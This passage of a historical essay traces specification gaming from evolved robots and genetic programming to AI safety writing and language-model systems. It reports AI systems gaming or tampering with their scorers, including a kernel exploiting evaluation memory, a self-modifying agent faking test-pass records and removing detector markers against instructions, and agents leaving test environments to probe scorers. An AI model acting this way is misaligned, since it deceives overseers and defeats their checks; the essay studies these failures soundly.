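The predictions come from averaging the real tests, with more weight on those that resemble the new gait. If tᵢ is the transferability found in test i, and dᵢ is the difference between that gait and the new one, a common version of the formula is

prediction = Σ(tᵢ / dᵢ²) / Σ(1 / dᵢ²)

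Suppose transferability runs from 0 to 1 and the robot has tried two gaits. One scored 0.9 and is at distance 1 from the new gait, and the other scored 0.1 and is at distance 3. Weighting each score by the inverse square of its distance gives a prediction of (0.9 + 0.011) / (1 + 0.111) = 0.82. The researchers compared gaits by how far the robot travelled, its average body height and the direction it faced at the end.

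With about ten real tests per run, this method produced gaits that went further on the real robot than those from any of the alternatives, including evolution on the robot itself with 20 tests. The gaits covered almost the same distance in simulation and in reality. The maps showed that some gaits could reach about 1,500 millimetres, so these were not the best possible.

Mouret and his colleagues argued that it is often easier to predict the simulator's errors than to use the real tests to predict distance directly. In many simulators, for example, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple height limit would identify these cases, as it would have identified Sims's grasshoppers.

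They also gave a general cause: "optimization algorithms have no reason to avoid exploiting every badly modeled phenomena". They pointed out that engineers usually have a sense of what their simulators get wrong and avoid it. They added that the problem affects every other kind of optimisation algorithm, and compared it to a failure to generalise, where the simulator corresponds to a few test conditions and the real world to many. GenProg's overfitted patches are an example of such a failure to generalise.

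In all this work, researchers blamed the simulator and did not question the score. Mouret's team accepted the distance their real robot covered as a measure of walking. A tall robot that covered the distance by toppling forwards would have toppled in much the same way in the simulator and in the laboratory, so its transferability would have been excellent.

### When the score points the wrong way

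A search can also fail when both the simulator and the score are correct. In the late 1980s the American researcher David Goldberg studied this kind of failure in genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm that usually represents candidates as strings of 0s and 1s and combines pieces of good strings to make better ones. He called a problem deceptive when the pieces that look good lead away from the best string.

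A small example has strings of four bits, scored by how many 1s they contain:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best string is 1111, but the eight strings that begin with 0 score 1.5 on average, while the eight that begin with 1 average 1.125. The same is true of every other position, so selection tends to replace 1s with 0s until the population consists of 0000. From there, changing any single bit lowers the score, and only changing all four at once raises it.

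The string 0000 gets 3 points because it is the second-best answer, and the best answer gets the most, so this isn't a case of gaming. The researcher would be satisfied with the highest-scoring string, but the search doesn't reach it. In gaming, the search finds a candidate with a high score, but the researcher is dissatisfied with what earned that score.

A stronger search therefore has opposite effects on the two problems. Trying all 16 strings would solve the deceptive problem immediately, but a stronger search for catapult designs would only have led the engineer to the toppling arm sooner.

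One experiment can suffer from both deception and gaming of the score. Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers were an example of deception, because a creature that kept pushing would have scored higher. Their unfolding creatures gamed the score and also prevented the evolution of real swimmers that could have beaten them. Taylor and Massey tried dividing the population into partly separate groups so that an early success could not take over the whole population, but they had not run enough experiments to say whether this helped.

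### Searching without the objective

Joel Lehman, who later helped organise the 2018 collection, and Kenneth Stanley thought that remedies of this kind did not address the cause. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argued that the objective itself could steer a search away from its goal. Their algorithm, novelty search, ignores the objective and selects candidates that do something new.

The researcher first decides how to describe a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description can simply be the point where it stops. The program then compares each candidate's behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones, and finds the k most similar. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them:

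ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Candidates with high novelty become parents, and the program adds some of the newest behaviours to the archive, so that returning to an old one later earns little.

Suppose a maze has a dead end that stops just short of the goal, with only a wall in between. Robot A stops in the dead end, 20 centimetres from the goal, where many others have stopped before it. Robot B goes back past the start into an empty passage and stops 150 centimetres away. With k = 3, the two kinds of score might be:

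| | Distance to the goal | Distances to the three nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 20 cm | 2, 3 and 4 cm | 3 |
| Robot B | 150 cm | 30, 40 and 50 cm | 40 |

If the program selects robots for being close to the goal, it chooses A, and A's descendants crowd into the dead end. Selecting for novelty favors B, which went into the empty passage. That passage may not lead anywhere, but once the dead end is full, another robot gains nothing by stopping there.

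Lehman and Stanley found that, in their maze, novelty search produced a successful robot after significantly fewer evaluations than a search based on distance to the goal. In harder mazes, the goal-based search almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. They also reported that novelty search did significantly better at making a two-legged robot walk.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more broadly that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information it gives about which way to go. Some evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley and Brian Woolley tried to evolve visitors' pictures again, scoring each candidate by its resemblance to the finished picture. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining novelty search with objectives, reports that their attempts never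 became as sophisticated as the originals. It also says the main drawback of novelty search is that it works poorly when the space to explore is very large. For example, a robot in an open field can keep finding new places to stop without ever coming near the goal.

Abandoning the objective doesn't remove every opportunity for gaming either. Novelty search still relies on a measure of how different two behaviours are, and a creature that exploded in Taylor and Massey's physics engine would have scored as extremely novel. The researcher also still needs a test for success. If a bug let a robot slip through the maze wall, novelty search would favour the robot for reaching a new place, and the test would then count it as a solution.

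### Growth and caution that nobody asked for

Genetic programming has a persistent problem called bloat. Over many generations, programs tend to get much longer without getting better at their task, because they accumulate code that has no effect, such as an instruction to add zero. This happens even when the fitness function counts only the tests a program passes, and so neither rewards nor penalises length.

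One explanation is that useless code protects the useful code. In the standard method, the computer makes a new program by replacing one randomly chosen piece of a parent. If the parent has ten instructions and needs them all, the replacement is bound to damage something. If it also has 90 instructions that do nothing, replacing one instruction hits the useful code only one time in ten. Both parents pass the same tests, but far more of the padded one's offspring still pass them. This protection depends on making a fixed number of changes per program. If every instruction has the same chance of changing, a longer program gets more changes and its useful instructions are no safer.

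Another, simpler explanation is that a short program has countless longer versions that do the same thing, so random changes that don't affect the score will usually produce a longer program.

In Tierra, by contrast, creatures evolved to be shorter. Each one used its own processor time to copy itself, so short parasites had the advantage. In genetic programming, the system does the copying, so a long program reproduces as easily as a short one.

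Researchers usually limit a program's size or subtract a penalty for each instruction, which again makes the score hard to choose. Suppose a correct program needs 40 instructions to pass ten tests. With a penalty of 0.1 per instruction, it scores 10 − 4 = 6. With a penalty of 0.3, it scores 10 − 12 = −2, which is lower than the 0 scored by an empty program that passes no tests.

Mutation rates can also evolve in a direction that harms the search. A researcher who doesn't know the best rate may store it in the genotype, hoping that evolution will find it. But most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a low rate has an immediate advantage. In an organism with 100 essential instructions, a 1 per cent chance of each instruction changing leaves about 37 per cent of offspring intact, while a 0.1 per cent chance leaves about 90 per cent intact. Other things being equal, after ten generations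 the lineage with the lower rate will be more than 8,000 times as large as the other. The lineage with the higher rate is more likely to produce a valuable improvement eventually, but it may die out first. Rates can therefore fall towards zero, and the population stops improving.

In 2008 a team that included Clune, Misevic and Ofria published a test of this with digital organisms. They found the mutation rate at which the organisms adapted fastest, then allowed the rate to evolve. It settled far below that optimum. In a simplified world where an organism never had to get worse before it could get better, the evolved rate came close to the optimum.

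The simulator and the fitness function may both be sound in these cases. Selection acts on every inherited trait that affects how many successful descendants a candidate has, including the amount of padding in its code and how often its offspring mutate. The researcher's mistake is to assume that selection acts only on what the fitness function measures.

The remedies for these problems don't carry over to a measure loophole:

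| Problem | Would a perfect simulator cure it? | Would a stronger search cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reality gap | Yes | No, it would find more errors |
| Deception | No | Yes |
| Bloat and falling mutation rates | No | No |
| Measure loophole | No | No, it would find more loopholes |

Researchers could study the reality gap systematically because they had a second measurement they trusted more than the first. Mouret and colleagues could compare 411 millimetres on the real robot with 1,294 in simulation. When a candidate exploits the measure itself, researchers can often check the score only against the opinion of someone who looks at the result. In principle, a person's judgement could replace the real robot in Mouret's procedure, and researchers could use a few inspections to predict which high scores to distrust.

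### Advice for people who write fitness functions

Lehman and colleagues offer practical lessons for dealing with loopholes in fitness measures, but no comparable method. They hope the stories will help practitioners by showing how common these obstacles are and how others overcame them. Much of the advice that follows from the collection is to distrust the fitness function, watch what the candidates do, and think about the task as an adversary would.

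On the first point, they write that experimenters often overestimate how well a number captures the quality they want, and compare this to confusing a map with the territory. A sudden, easy success is a reason to check what the number actually measures, as it was for Feldt with his brake controllers.

Krčah caught his upside-down jumpers by watching the candidates, which takes little time if the researcher looks only at the best few. But somebody has to recognise a bad result, and that may take an expert, as it did with the seismic layouts. A patch that reopens a security hole, for example, can look perfectly reasonable.

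The third piece of advice, and the hardest to follow, is to read one's own fitness function as an opposing lawyer would. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that grants wishes literally and to a lawyer who finds a loophole, which suggests this approach. Weimer's question about whether an empty program could pass the tests is an example.

One of their anecdotes shows how unnatural it is to think this way. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square an enormous distance away. The opposing programs expanded their boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The other students had prepared for strong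 moves, but this one had no value within the game.

Animal breeders have a shorter version of this advice, "you get what you select for." A breeder who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage may be selecting the ones that bully their neighbours away from the food. The breeder can't tell this from the egg counts, but might see it by watching the cage for an hour.

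## How AI safety writers took up the stories

Fairy tales about wishes teach much the same lesson as the breeders' rule, and Norbert Wiener applied it to machines decades before Sims bred his creatures. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that only what somebody has put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this belief led people to dismiss the dangers of automation.

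### Wiener's war game

Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained and their freedom to move. Learning programs also periodically studied their past games to find which weights best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours, they could clearly beat their programmers.

Wiener thought somebody might well use a learning machine to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machine couldn't learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Its designers would have to train it on a war game with rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, Wiener wrote, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while losing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

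This is a measure loophole, and Wiener described it more than 30 years before Sims published his falling creatures. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that couldn't be sold. He also pointed out that magic in stories often grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Lehman and colleagues drew on the same tradition in 2018 when they compared evolution to a genie.

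Wiener had no case of a machine that had gamed its score, since the checkers programs surprised people by playing well. But he worried about machines that act faster than people can understand them, so that nobody sees the mistake in time to correct it. In his example, the bottle manufacturer finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. The evolution researchers seldom faced this difficulty. Krčah, for instance, could watch his upside-down jumpers, change the measure and start again.

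### Tank photographs and smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to write at length about the risks of machines more intelligent than humans. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described two ways designers can fail. In a philosophical failure, they choose the wrong goal. In a technical failure, their system does not work as they think it does, which may become clear only outside the conditions in which they tested it.

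Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with the story of a neural network meant to recognise tanks, which Jakobi had told roboticists in 1997. In Yudkowsky's version, the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, rather than morning from afternoon as in Jakobi's. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. Better evidence was already in print, including Thompson's measurements of his tone detector at high and low temperatures.

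Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, then using them to reward much more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether the recogniser would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiling face. If it did, a superintelligent machine might earn more reward by filling the galaxy with such pictures than by making people happy.

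In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He saw reinforcement learning only as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of acting on them. He was right that a flaw in one type of network need not affect every learning system. But any other system for recognising happiness would also have to learn what happiness looks like from limited examples, and it too could give a high score to something its designers had never shown it.

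Hibbard had replaced his proposal in 2004 with a two-layer version. The machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and its actions would then be rewarded according to the happiness it recognised. People could correct its measure of happiness, at least while the machine still depended on their answers.

Yudkowsky added an argument to the tank story that the evolution researchers had not discussed. He considered this type of failure especially dangerous because the system seems to work until its circumstances change, and a gain in power is itself such a change. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so its designers would see exactly the behaviour they wanted until the machine had other ways to get smiles.

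### Why Omohundro expected machines to avoid Eurisko's trick

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even if its goal was only to play chess, unless its designers took special care. He retold the documented case of Eurisko's rule H59, which he called a parasite, and compared it to parasitism in companies and other human organisations.

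Omohundro expected advanced machines to work hard to avoid behaving like H59. Suppose a chess machine has the goal of winning games and keeps count of its wins in a register. If it considers changing the count to a million, it predicts no extra wins, so it has no reason to do it. It even has a reason to protect the register from tampering, since a false count would make it play worse. But if its goal is a high number in the register, changing the number is the best plan available.

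The prediction therefore depends on whether a system's goal refers to the world or to the record. Eurisko's credit rule used only the record, and an evolutionary algorithm uses only the score. Omohundro's argument also doesn't rule out a measure loophole, since a machine would protect a badly chosen goal as carefully as a good one.

### How the evolved radio became a warning

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the evolved circuits to many more readers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used them to answer people who hoped to avoid the dangers of AI by building tools that would only search for solutions and never act. Bostrom argued that a powerful enough search might return a solution that met the formal criterion in a way nobody had intended. He offered evolved hardware as evidence that even a simple search could do this.

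He described the tone detector's unconnected cells, the radio, and the circuits that depended on an oscilloscope or a soldering iron. He also described an experiment in which a biologist selected flour beetles for small populations. The beetles had fewer offspring and took longer to develop, as one might expect, but they also ate one another more often.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom called the general pattern "perverse instantiation". A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. He inferred that a superintelligent machine could find such solutions even after its designers had ruled out all the ones they could think of. The circuits support his point that designers can fail to foresee a solution. They give little evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because nothing in Thompson's or Layzell's equipment could anticipate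 an engineer's response.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues were writing for researchers who were building learning systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), they made reward hacking one of five practical research problems, and mentioned the radio in a single sentence. Comparing the two retellings with the original account shows how the story changed:

| Account | The task | The explanation |
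|---|---|---|
| Bird and Layzell (2002) | Oscillate at 25 kHz | Some high-scoring circuits seem to have amplified radio waves from PCs |
| Bostrom (2014) | Oscillate without a capacitor | The search turned the motherboard into a radio receiver |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Keep time | The circuit became a radio that picked up a nearby PC |

Neither retelling mentions that half of Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators, and both state the radio explanation as fact. Bostrom also wrote that other circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope or a soldering iron was connected. The original circuits depended on this equipment to work, which does not necessarily mean they sensed it. Readers who met the story in both places might have taken it for two pieces of evidence, but both retellings describe the same experiment.

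Amodei and his colleagues added a list of causes. A designer who cannot fully observe the goal may reward something easier to see, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. A complicated program has more bugs for an agent to exploit. A reward based on an abstract concept may need a learned model to recognise that concept, and the agent can fool the model. A measure that tracks the goal may stop doing so once it is strongly optimised, as in Goodhart's law. A reward may reinforce itself, as when a system shows a popular advert more often and so makes it more popular. Finally, the computer that calculates the reward is part of the world the agent acts in, so the agent may be able to tamper with it.

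"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed remedies that did not depend on finding each loophole. A designer could cap the reward, combine several measures, or deliberately leave in weaknesses that would trigger an alarm if the agent exploited them. The paper suggested that reward hacking might be a general problem because it had appeared in so many fields, and that it would probably become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. The variety of cases is a good reason to suspect a common cause. The forecast went beyond the evidence from the evolved circuits, which came from a simple search in a small laboratory.

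### Collecting the cases

In 2015, members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, began exchanging real examples of programs that had behaved badly. The opening post included Eurisko's H59 and a program that paused the game Tetris just before it would have lost. It also described a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its destination but not penalised for moving away, and so learned to ride in small circles.

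One contributor recalled hearing that Sims's first successful creatures were tall ones that fell towards their target. Others in the discussion could compare this with Sims's own sentence about falling and a passage from Hayles's essay. The detail about tall creatures was therefore circulating three years before the 2018 collection, though still as hearsay. The discussion also covered evolved creatures, a rule-based program and reinforcement learning together, which the original papers had rarely done.

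Lehman and colleagues posted the first version of their collection in March 2018, and it already included a passage on AI safety in the discussion near the end. They connect their "selection gone wild" stories with the "nascent field" of AI safety, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Superintelligence*. They suggest that digital evolution could help people develop intuitions about incentives, and so design safer reward functions. The introduction does not mention AI safety. It recommends the stories to researchers who use digital evolution, to evolutionary biologists, and to plant and animal breeders.

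In the later version, Lehman and colleagues no longer call AI safety "nascent", and they use more of the field's vocabulary, including negative side effects, reward hacking (also known as wire-heading) and AI alignment. They cite four general works on AI safety instead of two, along with papers on particular problems, including one by Krakovna. A new sentence in the conclusion mentions the implications for biology and for AI more broadly. The reference list also includes a 2019 paper by Lehman on evolutionary computation and AI safety.

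The connection to AI safety was therefore part of the collection from the beginning, but it was made in 2018. Amodei and his colleagues had borrowed an example from evolutionary computation in 2016, and researchers in that field cited them two years later. The passage is good evidence that the organisers understood the safety argument by then, but not that Sims or Punch had thought of it when their experiments went wrong.

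Krakovna published her list less than a month after the collection first appeared. She combined several existing lists, including those of Lehman's team, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and Gwern Branwen. Branwen, an independent writer, had investigated the tank story, concluded that it was probably a legend, and gathered documented examples that people could use instead.

The list began with about 30 examples, and readers sent in more through an online form. Krakovna checked whether each one fitted her definition and left out solutions that were merely surprising or poor. She later estimated that the list had taken her around ten hours, because other people had found and summarised most of the cases.

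She found that people who heard about one gamed score often replied that the designer could just close the loophole, but were less likely to say this after reading 50 examples. Even if one loophole seems obvious in hindsight, it is harder to believe that 50 separate teams all missed something obvious, so a long list is good evidence that loopholes are hard to foresee. The list can't be used to estimate a failure rate, for the same reason that the 2018 collection can't, and many of the designers in it did fix their loopholes.

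Krakovna also used the list to separate reward gaming, where the designer has chosen the wrong reward, from reward tampering, where the computer implements the reward wrongly. She counted the Q\*bert bug as tampering. She wrote that there were no real examples of an agent taking control of its reward channel, probably because the agents of the time could take too few kinds of action. This may be true of reinforcement learning, but H59 and the GenProg candidate that deleted its answer file had both tampered with their scoring. They could do so because they had access to it, though neither was very capable by later standards.

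### DeepMind's explanation of the causes

By April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues published their article on DeepMind's site, the list had grown to around 60 examples. The article's main examples come from reinforcement learning, and the researchers use them to explain why specifications fail. It includes none of the classic evolved cases from the 1990s.

One cause is reward shaping, which means giving a system small rewards along the way because the final goal is too hard to find by chance. The designers of one learning system wanted it to finish a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. It received points for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in 2016 that the boat scored about 20 per cent more than human players, although it kept crashing and catching fire.

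Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". To make them so, the designer gives each situation s a value Φ(s), and rewards a move from s to a new situation s′ by the change in value:

shaping reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the simplest form, which ignores any discount for later rewards. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the finish in metres. A boat that moves from 100 metres away to 90 gains 10 points and loses them if it goes back, so a full circle gains nothing. The cyclist in the LessWrong discussion gained 10 points for every 10 metres forward and lost none on the way back, so every circle added points. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the proof behind this rule in 1999. The rule guarantees that the small rewards won't distort the main objective, but it can't help if the main objective is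 wrong.

Another option is to learn the reward from human judgements, since it is often easier to recognise a good result than to define one. But when researchers used this method to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that the human judges thought it was holding the ball. Sims and Krčah relied on watching candidates to expose false scores, which works only if the watcher can see what is happening. The robot hand's judges had one camera view, so training rewarded whatever looked right from it.

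The article also replies to readers who find simulator bugs funny but irrelevant to the real world. Krakovna and colleagues call the underlying fault a failure of abstraction: the designers worked with a simplified picture of the world, and the system exploited what the picture left out. They imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume, perhaps without noticing, that the routing software has no security holes. A system clever enough to find such a hole could exploit it in a real city, much as Sims's twitching swimmers exploited flaws in their simulated water. The traffic system could also tamper with its objective by persuading drivers to choose destinations that are easier to reach.

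Krakovna and colleagues accept that gaming can be a good sign for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm pursues an objective, but it is a problem for people who want the intended result. They add that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that exploits a slight error in the specification, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Accurate specifications would then become more important as algorithms improve. The toppling catapult makes this plausible, but the article does not include an experiment comparing strong and weak algorithms on the same faulty reward. Krakovna and colleagues also think a very advanced system might take over its own computer and set its reward to a high value, the kind of tampering that Omohundro had expected advanced systems to resist.

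### Evolution with language models

Researchers later began to replace random mutation with large language models, which can read a program and write an altered version. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a language model and evolutionary selection to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system favoured the fastest kernels that produced the same output as a trusted program. The company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary versions.

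Outside users soon found that some of the results were false. One kernel with an enormous reported speed-up made the calculation slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let kernels avoid the check for correct output.

In an exploit of this type, the test might run the trusted program, store its answer in the chip's memory and then release that memory without clearing it. The evolved kernel would then request a block of the same size, happen to receive the one that still holds the answer, and return the answer without calculating anything. GenProg's candidate, by contrast, had passed by deleting the stored answer.

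In 2025 Sakana AI announced false results, and outsiders found the error. Sakana then wrote that its system had found a way to "cheat", described this as reward hacking and made the evaluation code more robust. In the 1990s Feldt had to work out for himself what his brake controllers were exploiting. Sakana's developers missed the error even though they had a name for this kind of failure and a large literature about it.

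In May 2025 a team that included Jeff Clune, one of the organisers of the 2018 collection, introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of programs that use a language model to write software. Each program can modify a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still works.

In a separate experiment, the team tested whether these programs could fix one of their own faults. The programs sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not, for example by writing a false record showing that tests had passed. The researchers scored them with a detector that looked for special markers in the records. Although the team had explicitly told the system not to remove the markers, one program did so. It got a perfect score because the detector found nothing to report, though the fault was still there.

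The researchers called this "objective hacking". It is scorer tampering and closely resembles the Eurisko case. In both, a program that could rewrite its own code changed the records that determined its score. The researchers found the change by inspecting the program's code and its history in the archive. Although Clune had helped collect dozens of such stories, the system could still disable his team's detector. But the team was looking for this kind of result and published it together with its successes.

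AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced the same month, also uses language models to evolve programs. In November 2025 the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported on using it for 67 mathematical problems. It sometimes exploited weaknesses in the programs that checked its answers, particularly when those programs tested a condition only approximately. For example, a checker might test whether a function is ever negative by calculating its value at 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function cos(2πx) would pass, because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it is −1 halfway between them. The mathematicians had to work hard to write checkers that the system could not exploit.

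Blind variation and a flawed test were enough to explain the behaviour of Avida's organisms, but may not be enough for these systems. Selection still favours any program that scores well, but the language model's changes aren't random. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing about software, including how tests fail, so it may propose an exploit before selection has favoured anything similar. The final score alone doesn't show how much the model and selection each contributed to the result.

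Systems can also seek out information about their scorers without evolutionary search. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had left their test environment seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

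## Does noticing the failure show that the general problem was recognised?

Whether the evolution researchers recognised the general problem depends on what "recognise" means. Sims prevented a gamed score in 1994 without having a name for the problem, while Sakana AI's developers missed one even though they knew the problem by name.

### Four meanings of recognition

The word can mean at least four things, which the engineer with the toppling catapult can illustrate:

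| Meaning | What the researcher does | The catapult engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an instance | Notices that one candidate earned its score in an unwanted way | Sees the 12-metre arm topple |
| Expecting more | Assumes that the same system will produce other cases, and guards against them | Watches the best catapult of every run |
| Stating a regularity | Writes that it happens in other systems too | Warns colleagues that their scores will go wrong as well |
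| Making it a research problem | Studies the failure itself, with definitions, measurements and remedies that others can test | Tries many scores on many tasks and counts how often each one fails |

A claim can also be broad or narrow. A researcher may have good methods for one kind of fault in one kind of system but none for other faults or systems.

The next table groups the main cases by what people wrote about them at the time. It leaves out Ray, who wanted his creatures to exploit one another, and Thompson, whose circuit did its task.

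| Case | Furthest point reached | What the claim covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1983 | Expecting more | Eurisko's evaluation of its own rules |
| Sims, 1994 | Expecting more | Errors in simulated physics |
| Yaeger, 1994 | Expecting more | Energy leaks in PolyWorld |
| Jakobi and colleagues, 1995 | Research problem | Errors in robot simulators |
| Mansanne and colleagues, 1999 | Stating a regularity | Fitness functions, from one example |
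| Taylor and Massey, 2001 | Stating a regularity | Fitness functions, from simulated creatures |
| Bird and Layzell, 2002 | Stating a regularity | Physical effects in evolved hardware |
| Feldt, 2002 | Stating a regularity | Faults in software |
| Ofria, 2005 | Expecting more | Organisms in Avida |
| Qi and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, 2015 | Research problem | Tests for repaired programs |
| Krčah and the carbon team | Seeing an instance | Known only from later recollection |

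Sims is the hardest case to judge. He wrote that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find bugs, including ones he hadn't found himself, and he did not limit this claim to his own program. But he was giving advice on how accurate a simulator of moving creatures needs to be. He described a gamed score in the same paper and did not extend the warning to scores, so it seems safer not to credit him with recognising the general problem.

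Lenat treated H59 as one example of a general way to get around Eurisko's evaluation, though he was writing about a single program. Yaeger's formula for a world's energy balance would have revealed any energy leak, which suggests that he expected other leaks. The case for saying that Ofria recognised the general problem depends on his remark to a journalist that he couldn't get his organisms to stop adapting.

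Mansanne and colleagues rank where they do mainly because their paper's title calls evolutionary algorithms debuggers of fitness functions in general. Feldt could rank higher, since other people could have tested his workbench, but he used it to study faults in software and did not investigate when or why a search games its score. Krčah was surprised when his second measure for jumping failed, so he probably wasn't expecting more trouble.

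### The argument that researchers had recognised it

The case that researchers recognised the general problem can start with Sims's word "inevitably", which he published in what became one of the best-known papers in the field. Feldt then relied on much the same prediction. His workbench for finding faults made sense only if evolution would keep exposing errors in programs it had never been tried on.

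By 2015, researchers in program repair could measure the effect by grading patches on tests that hadn't been used to choose them. The idea came from statistics, where holding back some data to check a model was already routine. Perhaps researchers saw no need to define a new general problem because overfitting was already a standard one.

This is a strong argument, but overfitting covers only some of the cases. Extra tests help when the score is based on a sample of what the researcher wants, because a larger sample would come closer to it. A tall creature that falls over on one simulated floor will fall just as far on a thousand new ones, so it will pass every extra test if the fitness formula stays the same.

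### The argument that they had not

The opposite argument is that researchers blamed each failure on a specific technical fault. Sims replaced his integrator, Feldt corrected the way his simulator handled exceptional values, and Qi's team traced the PHP patches to 8 discarded bits. These diagnoses were right, and each explained its failure so completely that nothing seemed left to study. Lehman and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers fix the bug, refocus the experiment and move on, and that "one-off surprises are collapsed into a single data point."

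They also knew of no earlier collection of such stories. Someone who had read only about the toppling creatures or only about the piled-up carbon atoms had little reason to look for a common cause.

Krčah's towers seem to support this view. He built on Sims's work, and Sims had published a precaution against tall bodies years earlier, but tall bodies still defeated two of Krčah's measures in a row. But Sakana's developers also repeated a known mistake, so a repeated mistake is weak evidence of what somebody knew. Researchers' written explanations are better evidence, and most identify only the faulty part.

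Some explanations do go further. Taylor and Massey wrote about fitness functions in general, and Mouret and his colleagues said in 2013 that every kind of optimisation algorithm exploits a badly modelled world. But the record before 2016 lacks a group that studied gamed measures in their own right, in more than one kind of system.

### Why so little followed

One possible reason is that patches were easy. Sims could change a few lines and have a new population three hours later. If so, researchers should have responded more thoroughly where repairs were harder, and on the whole they did. Robot builders, who faced months of trials on real machines, developed general methods. Lenat had to give up some of Eurisko's ability to improve itself. Taylor and Massey complained that a watertight specification would defeat the purpose of using evolution. The carbon team is an exception, since they lost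 a collaboration over the failure but no general lesson is known to have come of it at the time.

Another possible explanation is that the failures stayed inside the experiment, where a creature that toppled over hurt nobody. This fits many of the same cases, because robots and repaired programs are meant for use outside the laboratory. Two cases help to separate the explanations. H59 never left Eurisko, but Lenat still rebuilt part of the program. GenProg's candidate programs did affect the outside world, sending so much email that Amazon complained, but a sandbox was enough to deal with them. The effort needed for the repair predicts both responses better than whether the failure escaped, though these are only two cases.

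Publishing habits can explain why many stories stayed private, but not why so little followed from the published ones. A surprising result could lead to a research programme. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on Picbreeder when the eyes of an alien face moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. According to Lehman and colleagues, this gave him the idea for novelty search, a new algorithm that he and Lehman could build and test. By contrast, when a program gamed its score, researchers usually had reason only to write a better score, which is hard to turn into a paper.

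Hindsight may also make the response look more muted than it was. The cases in these tables span three decades and several fields, and people who already had the general problem in mind collected many of them. A researcher in 1999 might have known two or three. That is a good reason not to blame anyone for missing the pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some researchers described part of the pattern at the time.

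### The bicycle that rode in circles

In reinforcement learning, a gamed reward led to a general result within about a year. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learning system to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the abstract, they present the problem as solved and mention no difficulties.

The circling cyclist in the LessWrong discussion came from Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments. It earned points for riding towards its goal and lost none for riding away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm saw at once that the reward was responsible. In a passage of their paper quoted in Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they wrote that the behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

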